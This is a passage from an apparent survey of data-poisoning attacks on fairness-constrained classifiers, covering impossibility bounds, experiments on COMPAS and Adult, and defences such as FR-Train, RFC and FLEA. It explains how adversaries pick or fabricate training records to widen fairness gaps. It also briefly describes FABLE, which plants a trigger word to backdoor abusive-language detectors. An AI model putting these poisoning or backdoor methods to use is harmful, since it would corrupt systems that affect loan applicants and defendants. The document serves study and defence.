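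The lender can close the gap by approving every minority applicant who looks like a defaulter, which adds 495 errors, or by rejecting 17% of the majority's repayers, which adds 749. No combination of the two adds fewer than 495 errors, or 5% of the population. Under demographic parity, the same 100 records would add only 42 errors, because the lender could equalize approval rates by approving about 8% of the minority applicants it would otherwise reject. Equal opportunity leads to more errors here because the lender has to approve all 100 false repayers to match a true positive rate of 1, and it cannot tell them from the real defaulters.

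The loss is greatest when the minority makes up about √α of the population. Approving everyone in a smaller group would cause less loss. The adversary's records shift the rate of a group with share r by roughly α/r, provided a fixed fraction of the group is qualified, so they affect a larger group less. The two losses balance when r = α/r, or r = √α. Blum and colleagues proved that a learner can always keep the loss to this order, and that no learner can do better on populations like the one above, even with randomized, group-aware classifiers.

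In this construction the loss is at least √α/2, so small amounts of corruption do disproportionate harm. This lower bound is 5 times α when α = 1%, and 50 times α when α = 0.01%.

### Duplicates with the opposite label

Under equalized odds, the loss can stay near one half however small α is, provided that the minority is no larger than α. The adversary copies every minority record and gives the copy the opposite label. For each minority repayer the data now contain an identical defaulter, so any classifier, randomized or not, accepts the minority's repayers and defaulters at the same rate p. Equalized odds then requires both of the majority's rates to equal p as well. If half of the majority repays, the error rate among them is

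(1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2

for every p. With α = 1%, about 100 false records reduce the lender to guessing on the other 99% of its applicants. A little slack in the constraint barely helps. If the majority's rates may differ from the minority's by 0.1 in each direction, the error among the majority falls only to 0.4.

The same duplicates do little harm under equal opportunity, because the lender can approve every minority applicant and keep an accurate classifier for everyone else. Approving every minority applicant makes the minority's true positive rate 1.

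Predictive parity requires that, among the people the classifier accepts, the same proportion in each group is qualified. After the duplication, exactly half of the accepted minority members are qualified, no matter which ones the classifier accepts. The majority's proportion must then also be one half, which again means a 50% error rate. Blum and colleagues also define a stricter form of calibration, parity calibration, which requires both groups to be spread over the score bins in the same proportions. The duplicates give everyone in the minority a score of 0.5, so the constraint forces everyone in the majority to that score too.

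The table sets these results beside Konstantinov and Lampert's. A dash means that neither paper gives such a bound.

| Constraint | Accuracy lost while the constraint holds on the corrupted data | Excess gap forced in the true population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Order α | Order α/P₀ |
| Calibration by group | Order α | – |
| Equal opportunity | Order √α | Order α/P₁₀ |
| Equalized odds | Constant | At least order α/P₁₀ |
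| Predictive parity | Constant | – |
| Parity calibration | Constant | – |

### What a small loss of accuracy can hide

Blum and colleagues call their view more optimistic than Konstantinov and Lampert's, whose result they describe as a constant loss of accuracy. But the accuracy loss that Konstantinov and Lampert prove unavoidable is of order α, and only the gap can become constant. The misunderstanding may arise because Konstantinov and Lampert use "constant" for a loss that does not shrink as the data grow, while Blum and colleagues use it for one that does not shrink with α.

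The more important difference is that Blum and colleagues require equal rates only on the corrupted data. Suppose the minority makes up 1% of the population, α is 1%, and the benchmark classifier approves 40% of each group. The adversary adds 100 minority records that the benchmark approves to the 99 genuine ones, which raises the minority's measured approval rate to 70%. The classifier constructed in their proof lowers that rate to 40% by rejecting 43% of the minority applicants the benchmark would approve. This classifier satisfies demographic parity on the corrupted data and differs from the benchmark on fewer than 2 applicants in every 1,000, but it approves only 23% of real minority applicants, compared with 40% of the majority.

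With unlimited data, if a classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly on the corrupted data, its true gap is at most the rate-shift bound evaluated at the minority's share. This limit is of order α/P₀ when α is small compared with P₀, so the two papers are consistent. Randomization keeps the loss of accuracy small for some constraints, but a small group can still face a large gap.

### The fewest changes that force a chosen model

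Jo and colleagues turn the problem round and ask how few labels and groups an adversary must flip to make the learner return a chosen model. Let p and q be the shares of all records that belong to qualified minority members whom the target model rejects and accepts. Let r and s be the same shares for the majority. Under equal opportunity, the adversary must change at least

C = |ps − qr| / max(p + r, q + s)

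of the data, because a smaller change cannot make the target look perfectly fair. In the earlier example of 10,000 loans, C is 0.0025, or about 25 records, whereas the adversary who could only add records needed 100.

The formula equals the target's gap, as measured by Jo and colleagues, multiplied by the share of the smaller qualified cell and divided by the larger of the overall true positive and false negative rates. Hiding the gap therefore takes more changes when the gap is larger and fewer when that cell is smaller.

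The bound is exact when the target is the model the lender would have trained without a fairness constraint, provided that model is unique. Changing the recorded group does not affect any classifier's error rate, so the target is still the most accurate model. Once it also looks fair, the constrained learner has to return it.

For any other target, the adversary must do more than make it look fair. Jo and colleagues proved that, with at least two continuous features, infinitely many linear classifiers satisfy equal opportunity exactly. Some of these may be more accurate than the target, so the adversary first flips labels until the target is the most accurate model, then flips groups until it looks fair. The total number of flips is an upper bound on the minimum needed, and can be well above it. For instance, if the target is already the best fair model, no flips are needed.

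In a test on 6,000 synthetic records, Jo and colleagues changed the group on 3.2% of the training data. They aimed to make the learner return an ordinary logistic regression, which had an accuracy of 0.88 and a gap of 0.19 on test data. With a standard method of training under fairness constraints, the attack raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.14 and accuracy from 0.79 to 0.85. The noise-tolerant method of Celis and colleagues returned essentially the target model, although changing groups at random did almost as much damage to it, with a gap of 0.18. Accuracy rose because the attack removed the effect of a constraint that had lowered it, so a lender would probably welcome the result.

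### How much rests on the assumptions

Both lower-bound papers assume an all-knowing adversary, but their attacks use little of that knowledge, so assuming a less informed adversary would do little to weaken the impossibility results. In the four-profile example, the adversary follows a fixed recipe that depends on neither the learning algorithm nor the other records. It only has to know which population is the real one. An adversary that duplicates the minority's records needs only those records. Jo and colleagues' adversary needs more, because it has to know which training records the target model rejects.

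The result depends much more on the populations and hypothesis classes. Every applicant has one of four or five profiles, so the adversary can contradict a profile directly, and the learner has only two classifiers to choose from. Letting the learner toss a coin for each applicant with profile 3 or 4 halves the expected number of errors, from 100 to 50, and the excess gap, from 0.056 to 0.028, whichever population is real.

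This halving holds more generally for accuracy. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, studied learning without fairness constraints and proved that randomized classifiers reduce the unavoidable error under malicious noise from α/(1 − α) to half that. The learner needs a reasonable amount of data and must go beyond its original class of classifiers, for instance by mixing majority votes of several classifiers. Blanc also showed that deterministic classifiers can do about as well when no single combination of feature values makes up a noticeable share of the data. Loan files with dozens of fields probably come closer to this condition than a population with four profiles. The accuracy part of Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem is thus weaker outside its own setting, but Blanc's proofs do not cover the fairness gap.

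A proof by Blanc links fairness to robustness in an unexpected way. Multiaccuracy, a notion from the fairness literature, requires a predictor's errors to average roughly zero when weighted by each function in some class. Blanc showed that when an adversary corrupts only the labels, learning with the lowest possible error is essentially equivalent to achieving multiaccuracy. Here the functions are the learner's candidate classifiers, which need not correspond to protected groups. Still, the result shows that a fairness requirement does not always make a learner easier to attack.

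If the features fully determine the outcome, identical applicants with opposite outcomes are evidence of tampering. Blanc and colleagues studied algorithms whose output does not change when someone adds a contradictory pair like this. Under the duplication attack, such an algorithm would in effect learn nothing from the minority's records. Blanc and colleagues showed that algorithms can sometimes tolerate more noise if they use contradictions as clues to what the adversary did. But a contradiction does not reveal which of the two records is false, so a lender could notice that something was wrong with its minority data and still be unable to repair it.

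In proving their limits, Konstantinov and Lampert also assume that the learner has a single data set of unknown quality. They recommend stricter data collection and keeping a set of trusted data, even a small one. Guarantees become possible, they note, when the adversary can corrupt only the labels or only the protected attributes. They leave open whether an adversary who can choose which records to rewrite could force larger gaps.

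## Experiments with poisoned training sets

Chang and colleagues made constrained models less fair than unconstrained ones by adding only genuine records to the training data. On COMPAS, with one poisoned record for every ten clean ones (ε = 0.10, α = 0.091), the equalized-odds gap on clean test data rose from 0.06 to 0.37 for reductions and from 0.07 to 0.53 for post-processing. For an unconstrained model, the gap rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Other researchers have found much smaller effects with a different classifier, and almost none under demographic parity. Several related attacks have been tested only on models without a fairness intervention, so they provide no evidence about how robust interventions are.

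### Choosing which genuine records to add

Chang and colleagues trained logistic regressions on COMPAS and Adult. The COMPAS models predict whether a defendant will be re-arrested, with race as the protected attribute. Adult is a census data set, and the models trained on it predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. They averaged their results over 100 runs on COMPAS and 50 on Adult.

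Ideally, the adversary would find the poisoned set that does the most damage to the finished model. That is intractable, because each candidate set leads to a different constrained model. Chang and colleagues replace it with a simpler objective:

max over D_p of min over θ of [ loss(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)/n + λ · gap(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) ]

D_c is the set of n clean records, D_p is the poison, θ is the model's parameters and λ is the weight on the fairness gap. The learner solves the inner minimization, looking for a model that fits the combined data with a small measured gap. The adversary wants records that leave even the best such model with a large loss, a large gap or both.

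The adversary picks the poisoned records one at a time. It scores each candidate by the current model's loss on it, plus λ times the fairness gap that model would have if the whole poisoning budget consisted of copies of that candidate. It adds the highest-scoring record, updates the model slightly, and repeats. In the most effective version, the adversary updates a model with no fairness constraint as a stand-in for the real target.

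The table gives the results on COMPAS at ε = 0.10. The poison for the constrained models was chosen mainly to widen the gap, and the poison for the unconstrained model only to reduce accuracy.

| Model | Test gap, clean | Test gap, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained | 0.21 | 0.26 | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| Reductions, tolerance 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 94.0% | 80.6% |
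| Reductions, tolerance 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| Post-processing, exact | 0.07 | 0.53 | 87.4% | 71.6% |

At ε = 0.20, the constrained models were only slightly more accurate than always predicting the more common label, which would be right for about 61% of the clean records. Allowing the adversary to flip labels as well added little to the gap, which reached 0.39 for the stricter reductions model and 0.55 for post-processing.

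### Why the poison gathers in the smallest cell

Most of the poisoned records belonged to the smallest cell, people from the smaller racial group who were re-arrested. This cell makes up 7.2% of the clean data, or about 152 of 2,111 records, so a budget of 211 records can more than double it. (The paper calls the smaller group Black. In ProPublica's data, 3,175 of these 5,278 defendants are Black and 2,103 are white, so the paper seems to have swapped the labels. The numbers are unaffected.)

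The unconstrained model misclassified nearly all the poisoned records, so the attack is a real-data version of the loan example in which the adversary adds records that the model rejects. A rough calculation gives an effect of about the right size. If all 211 records go into the smallest cell, and the model misses every one but still recognises 85% of the 152 clean ones, the cell's measured true positive rate is 129/363, or 0.36. Post-processing lowers the other group's rate to match, which leaves a real gap of 0.49, compared with 0.53 in the experiment.

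Reductions can also change the model itself. At a tolerance of 0.01, the constrained model classified about 20% of the poisoned records correctly at ε = 0.10 and almost 40% at ε = 0.20, while its accuracy on the clean training data fell. The majority lost more accuracy than the minority, whereas the reverse was true in the unconstrained model.

Tighter constraints did worse because they made the model fit the false measurement more closely. A learner with a tolerance of 0.1 can leave part of the apparent gap uncorrected, but exact post-processing has to remove all of it, and each additional correction moves the model further from equal treatment of real defendants.

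The effects on Adult were smaller. When the adversary could only select records, the largest test gaps were 0.12 for the stricter reductions model, up from 0.04, and 0.19 for post-processing, up from 0.03. The unconstrained model's gap did not grow. When the adversary could flip labels, the two gaps reached 0.23 and 0.34. But flipping the labels of randomly chosen records gave a gap of 0.24 for both models, so much of this damage required no optimisation. The link between the strictness of the constraint and harm was also less consistent. Under one of the label-flipping attacks, the model with the loosest constraint had a gap of 0.18 and the two stricter models averaged 0.09, although post-processing varied widely from run to run.

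### The people missing from the test data

A logistic regression trained on all the COMPAS records is only about 67% accurate, compared with 53% for always predicting the same label. Chang and colleagues thought such a weak model would reveal little about poisoning. They trained a preliminary classifier on the whole data set, kept the 60% of records with the smallest loss, and drew the clean training data and the test data from those. Accuracy rose to 94%. They gave the other 40%, which they call hard examples, to the adversary, where they made up 2,112 of its 2,639 candidates.

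The poisoned records are genuine, but many describe types of people excluded from the test data. When a constrained model learned to classify more of these people correctly, its test results did not reflect the improvement. In practice, such defendants would continue to appear, and a model trained without them would have learned from an unrepresentative sample. It is unknown how much the same attack would change the gap on the full COMPAS data.

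Adding randomly chosen hard examples raised the test gap only to 0.13 for the stricter reductions model and 0.15 for post-processing, so the choice of records accounts for most of the damage.

A large supply of hard examples in the smallest cell, relative to the adversary's budget, probably helps explain why COMPAS suffered more than Adult, even though Adult's smallest cell is a smaller share of the clean data (2.6%). The group and label shares in the paper imply that roughly 590 of the COMPAS candidates were hard examples from the smallest cell, nearly three times the adversary's budget. Adult had about 610 such examples for a budget of roughly 1,540. Because the adversary could use only genuine records, it had to fill the rest of the Adult budget with records that the model handled well or that came from other cells.

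A plainer limit is that both data sets are small tables on which the researchers trained linear models.

### A smaller effect in a second experiment

Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, reran these attacks on COMPAS with a support vector machine, another linear method, instead of logistic regression. They used the same preprocessing and data sizes, including the hard examples, and averaged over five runs. At ε = 0.10, adversarial sampling raised the test gap from 0.08 to 0.14 for reductions with a tolerance of 0.05, and from 0.10 to 0.16 for post-processing. The attack that had earlier given post-processing a gap of 0.53 seemed much weaker against the support vector machine.

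The choice of attack may explain part of the difference. Van and colleagues describe a version in which the adversary's working model includes an approximate fairness penalty. In the original experiments, that version was much weaker than the one with an unconstrained working model, and gave gaps of 0.21 for the stricter reductions model and 0.25 for post-processing. The looser tolerance may also have helped the reductions model, but it cannot explain the result for post-processing.

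Van and colleagues also designed their own attack, in which the adversary evaluates each candidate by its combined effect with the poison already chosen. When the attack targeted only fairness, poison selected from genuine records produced test gaps of about 0.19 for both interventions. When it targeted only accuracy, the reductions model's accuracy fell from 95% to 80%, but the model looked slightly fairer than it did without any attack, with a gap of 0.06.

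Their results for demographic parity differ much more from the original finding:

| Model | Test gap, clean | Selecting records | Also altering a feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reductions, tolerance 0.12 | 0.175 | 0.195 | 0.246 |
| Reductions, tolerance 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.159 |
| Post-processing, exact | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.031 |

Selecting records hardly changed the gap, and tighter constraints gave smaller gaps under attack as well as without it. The rate-shift bound of Blum and colleagues may explain this. The smaller group makes up about 40% of the clean COMPAS data, so at α = 0.091 corruption can move its measured approval rate by at most 0.20. The true positive rate of the cell that makes up 7.2% of the data can move by at most 0.58. A stronger attack might still change the gap more, because Van and colleagues' adversary optimises a covariance that only approximates demographic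 parity.

### Early attacks on models without a constraint

In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) aimed to widen the difference in acceptance rates between groups while keeping accuracy high. Their adversary labels every disadvantaged member of a validation set positive and every advantaged member negative, regardless of their true labels, then searches for poisoned training records that maximise the trained model's loss on these labels. A model that got every label wrong would reject the whole disadvantaged group and accept the whole advantaged group. To improve a poisoned record, the adversary calculates how a small change in its features would shift the trained model, then moves the features in the direction that most increases the loss, within the range found in the real data.

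The attack widened the acceptance gap on COMPAS and on synthetic data, with a moderate effect on accuracy. A standard attack on accuracy changed fairness much less. The fairness attack also worked when the adversary had only similar data and a substitute model. Above about 20% poison, however, this version became erratic, and accuracy fell sharply enough to attract attention. Poison optimised against logistic regression transferred well to support vector machines and naive Bayes, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests. An adversary therefore does not always need to know the exact model, at least when the models are similar.

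*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of gradient calculation for its influence attack. The attack's objective adds the model's ordinary loss to the covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary, so the adversary can balance damage to accuracy against damage to fairness. The paper's anchoring attack needs no gradients. The adversary picks a real person and adds records within a chosen distance of that person, with the same group and the opposite label, to favour the advantaged group and penalise the disadvantaged one. The experiments set this distance to zero, so the added records were much like the contradictory duplicates in Blum and colleagues' proof about equalized odds.

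On German credit records, COMPAS and a drug use survey, the influence attack harmed fairness most, and the anchoring attack usually harmed it more than the attack by Solans and colleagues. Van and colleagues describe the target models as trained under a fairness constraint, but Mehrabi and colleagues used an ordinary classification loss with no fairness constraint.

### A theorem about unlimited poison

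Chan and Tong aim for the most unfair model possible, one that accepts everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other. Their theorem concerns naive Bayes, a classifier that compares the two labels by a simple product:

P(Y = y) · P(S = s | Y = y) · Πᵢ P(Xᵢ = xᵢ | Y = y)

S is the group, coded 0 or 1, and the Xᵢ are the other features. The adversary adds records whose label equals their group, with random values for the other features. It also balances the two labels so that the first factor favours neither. As the poison accumulates, the other features become uninformative about the label, while the group factor increasingly favours the label that matches the group. In the limit, the model predicts the label that matches the group regardless of the other features, which gives a gap of 1 for both demographic parity and equalized odds.

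The theorem does not specify how much poison is needed, which can be a great deal. With 1,000 clean records spread evenly over the four cells, adding 500 poisoned records to each of the two matching cells makes the group factor favour the matching label by 3 to 1. Strong evidence in the other features could still outweigh that, although the poison weakens this evidence too. The adversary needs 49,000 poisoned records in total to reach odds of 99 to 1.

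The practical attack uses real feature values, which are more efficient. The adversary trains a surrogate model, finds people whose predicted label differs from their group, and adds copies of them with the label changed to match. It builds 100 candidate data sets this way and keeps the one with the best balance of unfairness and accuracy on separate data.

Chan and Tong tested naive Bayes, logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on the same three data sources as Mehrabi and colleagues. In their main comparison, the adversary added as many records as the clean data contained, so α = 0.5. The equalized-odds gap rose by between 0.16 and 0.83 and reached 1 in four of the twelve combinations of classifier and data source. Accuracy fell by between 4 and 42 percentage points.

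The accuracy losses make it hard to accept Chan and Tong's description of their attack as stealthy, at least at this budget. For logistic regression on COMPAS, it raised the gap by 0.77 and lowered accuracy by 28 points, while the random anchoring attack raised the gap by 0.67 and lowered accuracy by 13 points. Chan and Tong's attack had a clearer advantage on decision trees, where anchoring often failed to widen the gap. By the counts in the paper, a maximally unfair model, which simply predicts the group, would be right for about 51% of the COMPAS records, less than the 55% from giving everyone the same label. An adversary who wants to stay unnoticed would therefore have to settle for less unfairness.

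### Two fair classifiers beside an unconstrained baseline

The master's thesis *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ruiz Guinazu, 2026) compares two constrained forms of logistic regression with an ordinary one on five data sets. Both constraints approximate demographic parity by limiting a covariance with the protected attribute. Zafar and colleagues' method limits the covariance between that attribute and each person's distance from the decision boundary, while a maximum-entropy method uses the predicted probabilities instead of the distance. The thesis uses two attacks from earlier work: Solans and colleagues' gradient-based attack, run with a surrogate model, and Jo and colleagues' attack, which changes people's recorded groups.

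Neither attack had a statistically significant effect on the unconstrained model. Under the gradient-based attack, the Zafar model became less fair without losing accuracy, while the maximum-entropy model generally stayed fairer but lost some accuracy. This difference may be because distances from the boundary have no upper limit, so a few extreme records can shift their covariance greatly, whereas probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Under the group-changing attack, both constrained models were most vulnerable when the constraint was tight.

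Ruiz Guinazu concludes that enforcing fairness introduces the vulnerability, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. If an unconstrained model does not take the protected attribute as an input, changing recorded groups cannot affect it, so the unconstrained half of the comparison may have been certain to show no effect. The gradient-based attack is a better test, but its designers had found that it did make unconstrained logistic regression less fair on COMPAS. The lack of a significant effect may also reflect low statistical power. The thesis uses five-fold cross-validation and a signed-rank test for pairwise comparisons, and with only five pairs that test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625.

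Poisoning research has also moved beyond tabular classifiers with explicit constraints. At ICLR 2024, Liu and colleagues presented an attack on fair representation learning, in which a neural network re-encodes each record to hide the person's group. The poison makes the group recoverable again. FABLE, an attack on abusive-language detectors, plants a trigger such as a rare word in harmless posts associated with a minority group and relabels them as abusive, so the detector learns to flag posts that contain the trigger. Unlike the other attacks, this one may have little effect on a fairness gap measured on posts without the trigger.

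### How the experiments compare

| Study | Poisoning budget | What the adversary knows | Data | Intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solans and colleagues | Varied, to beyond 20% | Everything, or only similar data | COMPAS, synthetic | None |
| Chang and colleagues | ε up to 0.20 | Clean data, model type, constraint | COMPAS, Adult | Reductions, post-processing |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | ε up to 1 | Clean data and model; also test data for the influence attack | German credit, COMPAS, drug use | None |
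| Van and colleagues | ε up to 0.15 | Training data, model type, constraint | COMPAS, Adult | Reductions, post-processing |
| Chan and Tong | ε up to 1 | Training data, a surrogate of the same type | German credit, COMPAS, drug use | None |
| Ruiz Guinazu | Varied | Similar data for the gradient-based attack | Adult, bank marketing, COMPAS, German credit, law school | Two constrained logistic regressions |

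Only three of the six studies attack a model with a fairness intervention. In both studies of reductions and post-processing, the adversary knows the training data and the constraint, so these experiments do not show how well an outsider with similar data would do. The poisoning budgets are also hard to compare. At ε = 1, the adversary supplies half of all the training records, and changing the fairness method would not solve a lender's problems at that level of poisoning. Every study uses COMPAS, which has roughly 5,000 to 6,000 defendants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used different data.

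### Whether the constraint or the small cell is to blame

The best evidence against the fairness constraint is that the same poisoned data harmed constrained models more than unconstrained ones. In one of their attacks, Chang and colleagues chose records to reduce accuracy, without considering the target's fairness constraint. On COMPAS, this cut accuracy to 87.6% for the unconstrained model, 78.0% for the stricter reductions model and 70.8% for post-processing. A few hundred unusual records in a small cell had little influence on the unconstrained model, but the constrained models had to match that cell's error rates.

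This comparison is less damning for the fairness gap. Under the same poison, the test gap was 0.26 for the unconstrained model, 0.27 for post-processing, and 0.19 and 0.30 for reductions with loose and strict tolerances, respectively. The stricter constrained models lost their initial advantage but ended up only about as unfair as the unconstrained one. The gaps of 0.37 and 0.53 came from poison chosen to widen the gap, and the paper gives no test gap for an unconstrained model trained on that poison. The claim that attacked fair models discriminate more than unconstrained ones therefore rests on comparing models that faced different attacks.

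Other results suggest that the vulnerability comes from the small cell rather than the constraint. Demographic parity is also a constraint, but Van and colleagues found that enforcing it more strictly on COMPAS did not widen the gap under attack. Solans and colleagues, Mehrabi and colleagues, and Chan and Tong all widened the gaps of unconstrained models, though often with far more poison.

The two explanations complement each other. In ordinary training, 152 records out of 2,111 have little influence on how the model treats everyone else. Equalized odds gives their error rate the same weight as that of a cell four times the size, which gives an adversary a reason to target them. The size of the cell then determines how much poison the adversary needs. The contrast between COMPAS and Adult suggests that the supply of suitable records also matters. A cleaner test would vary the size of the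 smallest cell while keeping the constraint and the type of poison fixed, which none of these studies did.

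## Training methods designed to withstand corrupted data

Konstantinov and Lampert's impossibility results apply to learners that have only one corrupted data set. A defence can do better only by assuming that the adversary cannot corrupt everything, for example that a small trusted sample or most of the data sources remain clean. FLEA, which compares data sources with each other, has the strongest guarantee. Given enough data, it recovers the population's fairness gap as long as more than half of the sources are clean. Several other defences did well in experiments but have no such guarantee, and few of those experiments used an attack designed to defeat the defence being tested.

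### A second discriminator trained on trusted data

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, train three models together. A classifier predicts each person's label. A fairness discriminator tries to guess the person's group from that prediction. A robustness discriminator receives training records carrying the classifier's predictions, mixed with trusted records carrying their own labels, and tries to tell them apart. The classifier minimises

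L₁ + λ₁L₂ + λ₂L₃

where L₁ is the prediction loss, L₂ and L₃ measure how well the two discriminators do, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each one counts. If poison has misled the classifier, its predictions clash with the trusted labels and L₃ is large. The robustness discriminator also supplies weights, so that training records resembling the trusted ones count for more.

With the best possible fairness discriminator, L₂ equals the mutual information between group and prediction, which is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. This theorem and a similar one for L₃ show what the training minimises, but neither bounds the damage an adversary can do. The classifier controls only the predicted labels, so if the adversary has altered features or groups, the robustness discriminator may be able to separate the two sets whatever the classifier predicts. In that case, only the weights can help.

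In the experiments, the adversary flipped 10% of the training labels, all in one group, to reduce accuracy. The table compares FR-Train with adversarial debiasing, an earlier method that has only the fairness discriminator. The ratio is the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates divided by the higher, so 1 is perfectly fair.

| Data | Method | Ratio, clean | Ratio, poisoned | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned |
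| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | Adversarial debiasing | 0.846 | 0.813 | 68.0% | 57.0% |
| COMPAS | FR-Train | 0.838 | 0.846 | 67.6% | 67.0% |
| Adult | Adversarial debiasing | 0.850 | 0.755 | 76.7% | 56.3% |
| Adult | FR-Train | 0.828 | 0.847 | 82.4% | 80.9% |

The weights matter about as much as the discriminator. Without them, FR-Train's accuracy on poisoned COMPAS data was 62.4%, roughly halfway between the full method and a version with no robustness discriminator. FR-Train's advantage over other fairness methods on COMPAS is less clear than it appears in the table. A reweighting method with no protection against poisoned data kept its accuracy of 67.1% under the same attack, while FR-Train averaged 65.3% over ten repetitions of the experiment.

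The trusted sample was 5% as large as the training set, and its labels came from paid online workers, who guessed whether the defendant in each COMPAS record would reoffend. The researchers averaged up to eleven guesses per record. The resulting labels were about as accurate as a logistic regression, which was right 66% of the time, so roughly a third of them were wrong. Replacing the workers' labels with the true ones raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point and the ratio from 0.846 to 0.899.

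FR-Train did much worse when an adversary had tampered with the validation sample. In a later COMPAS experiment by some of the same researchers, its accuracy was 62.0% with clean validation labels and 50.2% when 10% of those labels had been flipped, as in the training set. The comparison suggests that who made the errors in the trusted labels matters more than how many there are.

### Why ordinary filters discard genuine minority records

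A common defence that needs no trusted sample is to drop the records with the highest loss, because a model usually fits correctly labelled records better than mislabelled ones. But the model also fits a small cell poorly, since that cell contributes little to the total loss, so its genuine members can look mislabelled.

*Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (Roh, Whang and colleagues, 2021) showed that filtering out high-loss records can worsen fairness, using COMPAS with gender as the protected attribute. The smallest cell had the highest loss throughout training, so a loss filter would remove the largest share of its records. With 10% of the labels flipped, filtering raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6% but widened the equalized-odds gap (measured between each group and the overall rate) from 0.123 to 0.145. On synthetic data, however, filtering narrowed the gap from 0.557 to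 0.424.

Their remedy limits how much of the selected data each cell can supply:

1. Sort the records from lowest to highest loss.
2. Go down the list, keeping each record unless it would push its cell over the cell's cap or the total over the estimated number of clean records.
3. Train on the selection, weighting each cell up to its cap if it has fallen short.
4. Raise the cap for whichever group has the higher loss on a given label, lower the other group's, and repeat.

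Finding the best selection is a strongly NP-hard knapsack problem, so step 2 finds a good selection that may not be the best. The method requires the share of clean records, which the researchers assumed they knew. They suggest estimating it with cross-validation.

On synthetic data with 10% of the labels flipped, the method reached 72.7% accuracy and a gap of 0.064, slightly better than FR-Train with its trusted sample. The COMPAS result is much weaker because, although the gap was only 0.044, accuracy was 52.1%, about the same as predicting one label for everyone. A model that barely distinguishes between people can have a small gap for that reason alone.

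Loss-based selection also cannot catch poisoned examples that the model already classifies correctly. In the earlier loan example, the accepted minority borrowers who hid the gap have low loss, so they would be among the first to pass the filter.

### Looking for outliers within each cell

Poisoned records that look normal among all positive records may still stand out among the positive records of one group. In *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) use this to build a filter called Robust Fair Classification (RFC). For each combination of group and label, RFC finds the direction in which the records vary most and scores each record by its distance from the centre along that direction. The most extreme tenth of the records on each side becomes a candidate set for removal, which gives eight sets when there are two groups and two labels.

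RFC then retrains the fair classifier eight times, leaving out a different set each time, and tests the results on clean validation data. It permanently removes the set whose absence gives the best combination of accuracy and fairness, then repeats the process. The validation step protects genuine minority records that look unusual, because removing them would normally worsen the combination of accuracy and fairness.

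To test the filter, the researchers built F-Attack, which searches for records that a fair model would find hardest to classify. A second version keeps the poisoned records near the centre of their own cell, where RFC is least likely to flag them. The table shows results for the second version on Adult, with one poisoned record for every ten clean ones. The gap is the difference in true positive rates. SEVER is a general filter that looks for records with an unusual influence on the model's parameters.

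| Defence | Gap, clean | Gap, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.037 | 0.201 | 81.7% | 79.9% |
| SEVER | 0.040 | 0.044 | 81.2% | 77.2% |
| FR-Train | 0.052 | 0.056 | 80.5% | 77.6% |
| RFC | 0.041 | 0.049 | 81.1% | 80.9% |

All three defences kept the gap small, but RFC was the most accurate. The attack did little damage on COMPAS even without a defence, so those results are weaker evidence of how well the defences work.

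Xu and colleagues also prove that poisoned records score higher than clean ones on average if they lie far enough away. The proof assumes that the clean records in a cell follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. If the cell has K clean records for each poisoned one, and the centre of the poison lies γσ from the clean centre, the result holds when

γ² > (K + 1)²/(K − 1)

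For K = 10, the poison must be at least 3.7 standard deviations away, and for K = 100 at least 10.2. The theorem requires K > 1, so it doesn't apply once the adversary supplies half of a cell. That happens easily in small cells. Chang and colleagues' adversary could more than double the smallest COMPAS cell, and in such a cell the clean records may look like the outliers.

### Comparing whole sources

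Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *FLEA*, consider a learner that receives data from several sources and knows which records came from which source. The adversary can rewrite everything in some of the sources but cannot touch the rest, which must be a majority. For each pair of sources, FLEA adds up three numbers:

- discrepancy, the largest difference between the sources in any candidate classifier's error rate
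- disparity, the largest difference between them in any candidate's demographic-parity gap, taking its direction into account
- disbalance, the difference in the share of people who belong to one group

If all three are small, training on either source leads to similar accuracy and fairness.

Suppose a lender buys data from five brokers, two of them dishonest. The honest brokers' datasets differ from each other by 0.05. The dishonest brokers have colluded to supply identical datasets, which differ from the honest ones by 0.40. For each broker, FLEA sorts the differences between its dataset and all five, including a zero for itself, and takes the third smallest. An honest broker's differences are 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.40, so its score is 0.05. A dishonest broker's are 0, 0, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, so its score is 0.40. FLEA keeps the three brokers with the lowest scores and pools their data,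 which any fairness-aware training method can then use. Collusion doesn't help the adversary, because with only two dishonest brokers, the third-smallest difference for each of them must come from a comparison with an honest broker.

Computing discrepancy and disparity exactly is intractable, so FLEA estimates each by training a classifier. For disparity, the classifier learns to predict a person's group in one source and the opposite group in the other. If the sources are alike, these tasks conflict and the classifier does no better than chance. A classifier that does well on both has found a rule whose unfairness differs between the sources.

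The main theorem assumes that all the clean sources come from the population itself. With enough records per source, the fairness gap and error rate on the filtered data are then close to their population values for every candidate classifier at once. These differences shrink roughly as the inverse square root of the number of records, whatever the adversary does. The guarantee holds even if the adversary controls almost half of the records, whereas in a single pooled data set, controlling 1% is enough to force a lasting error. Iofinova and colleagues point out that the guarantee disappears if someone merges the sources before the learner sees them.

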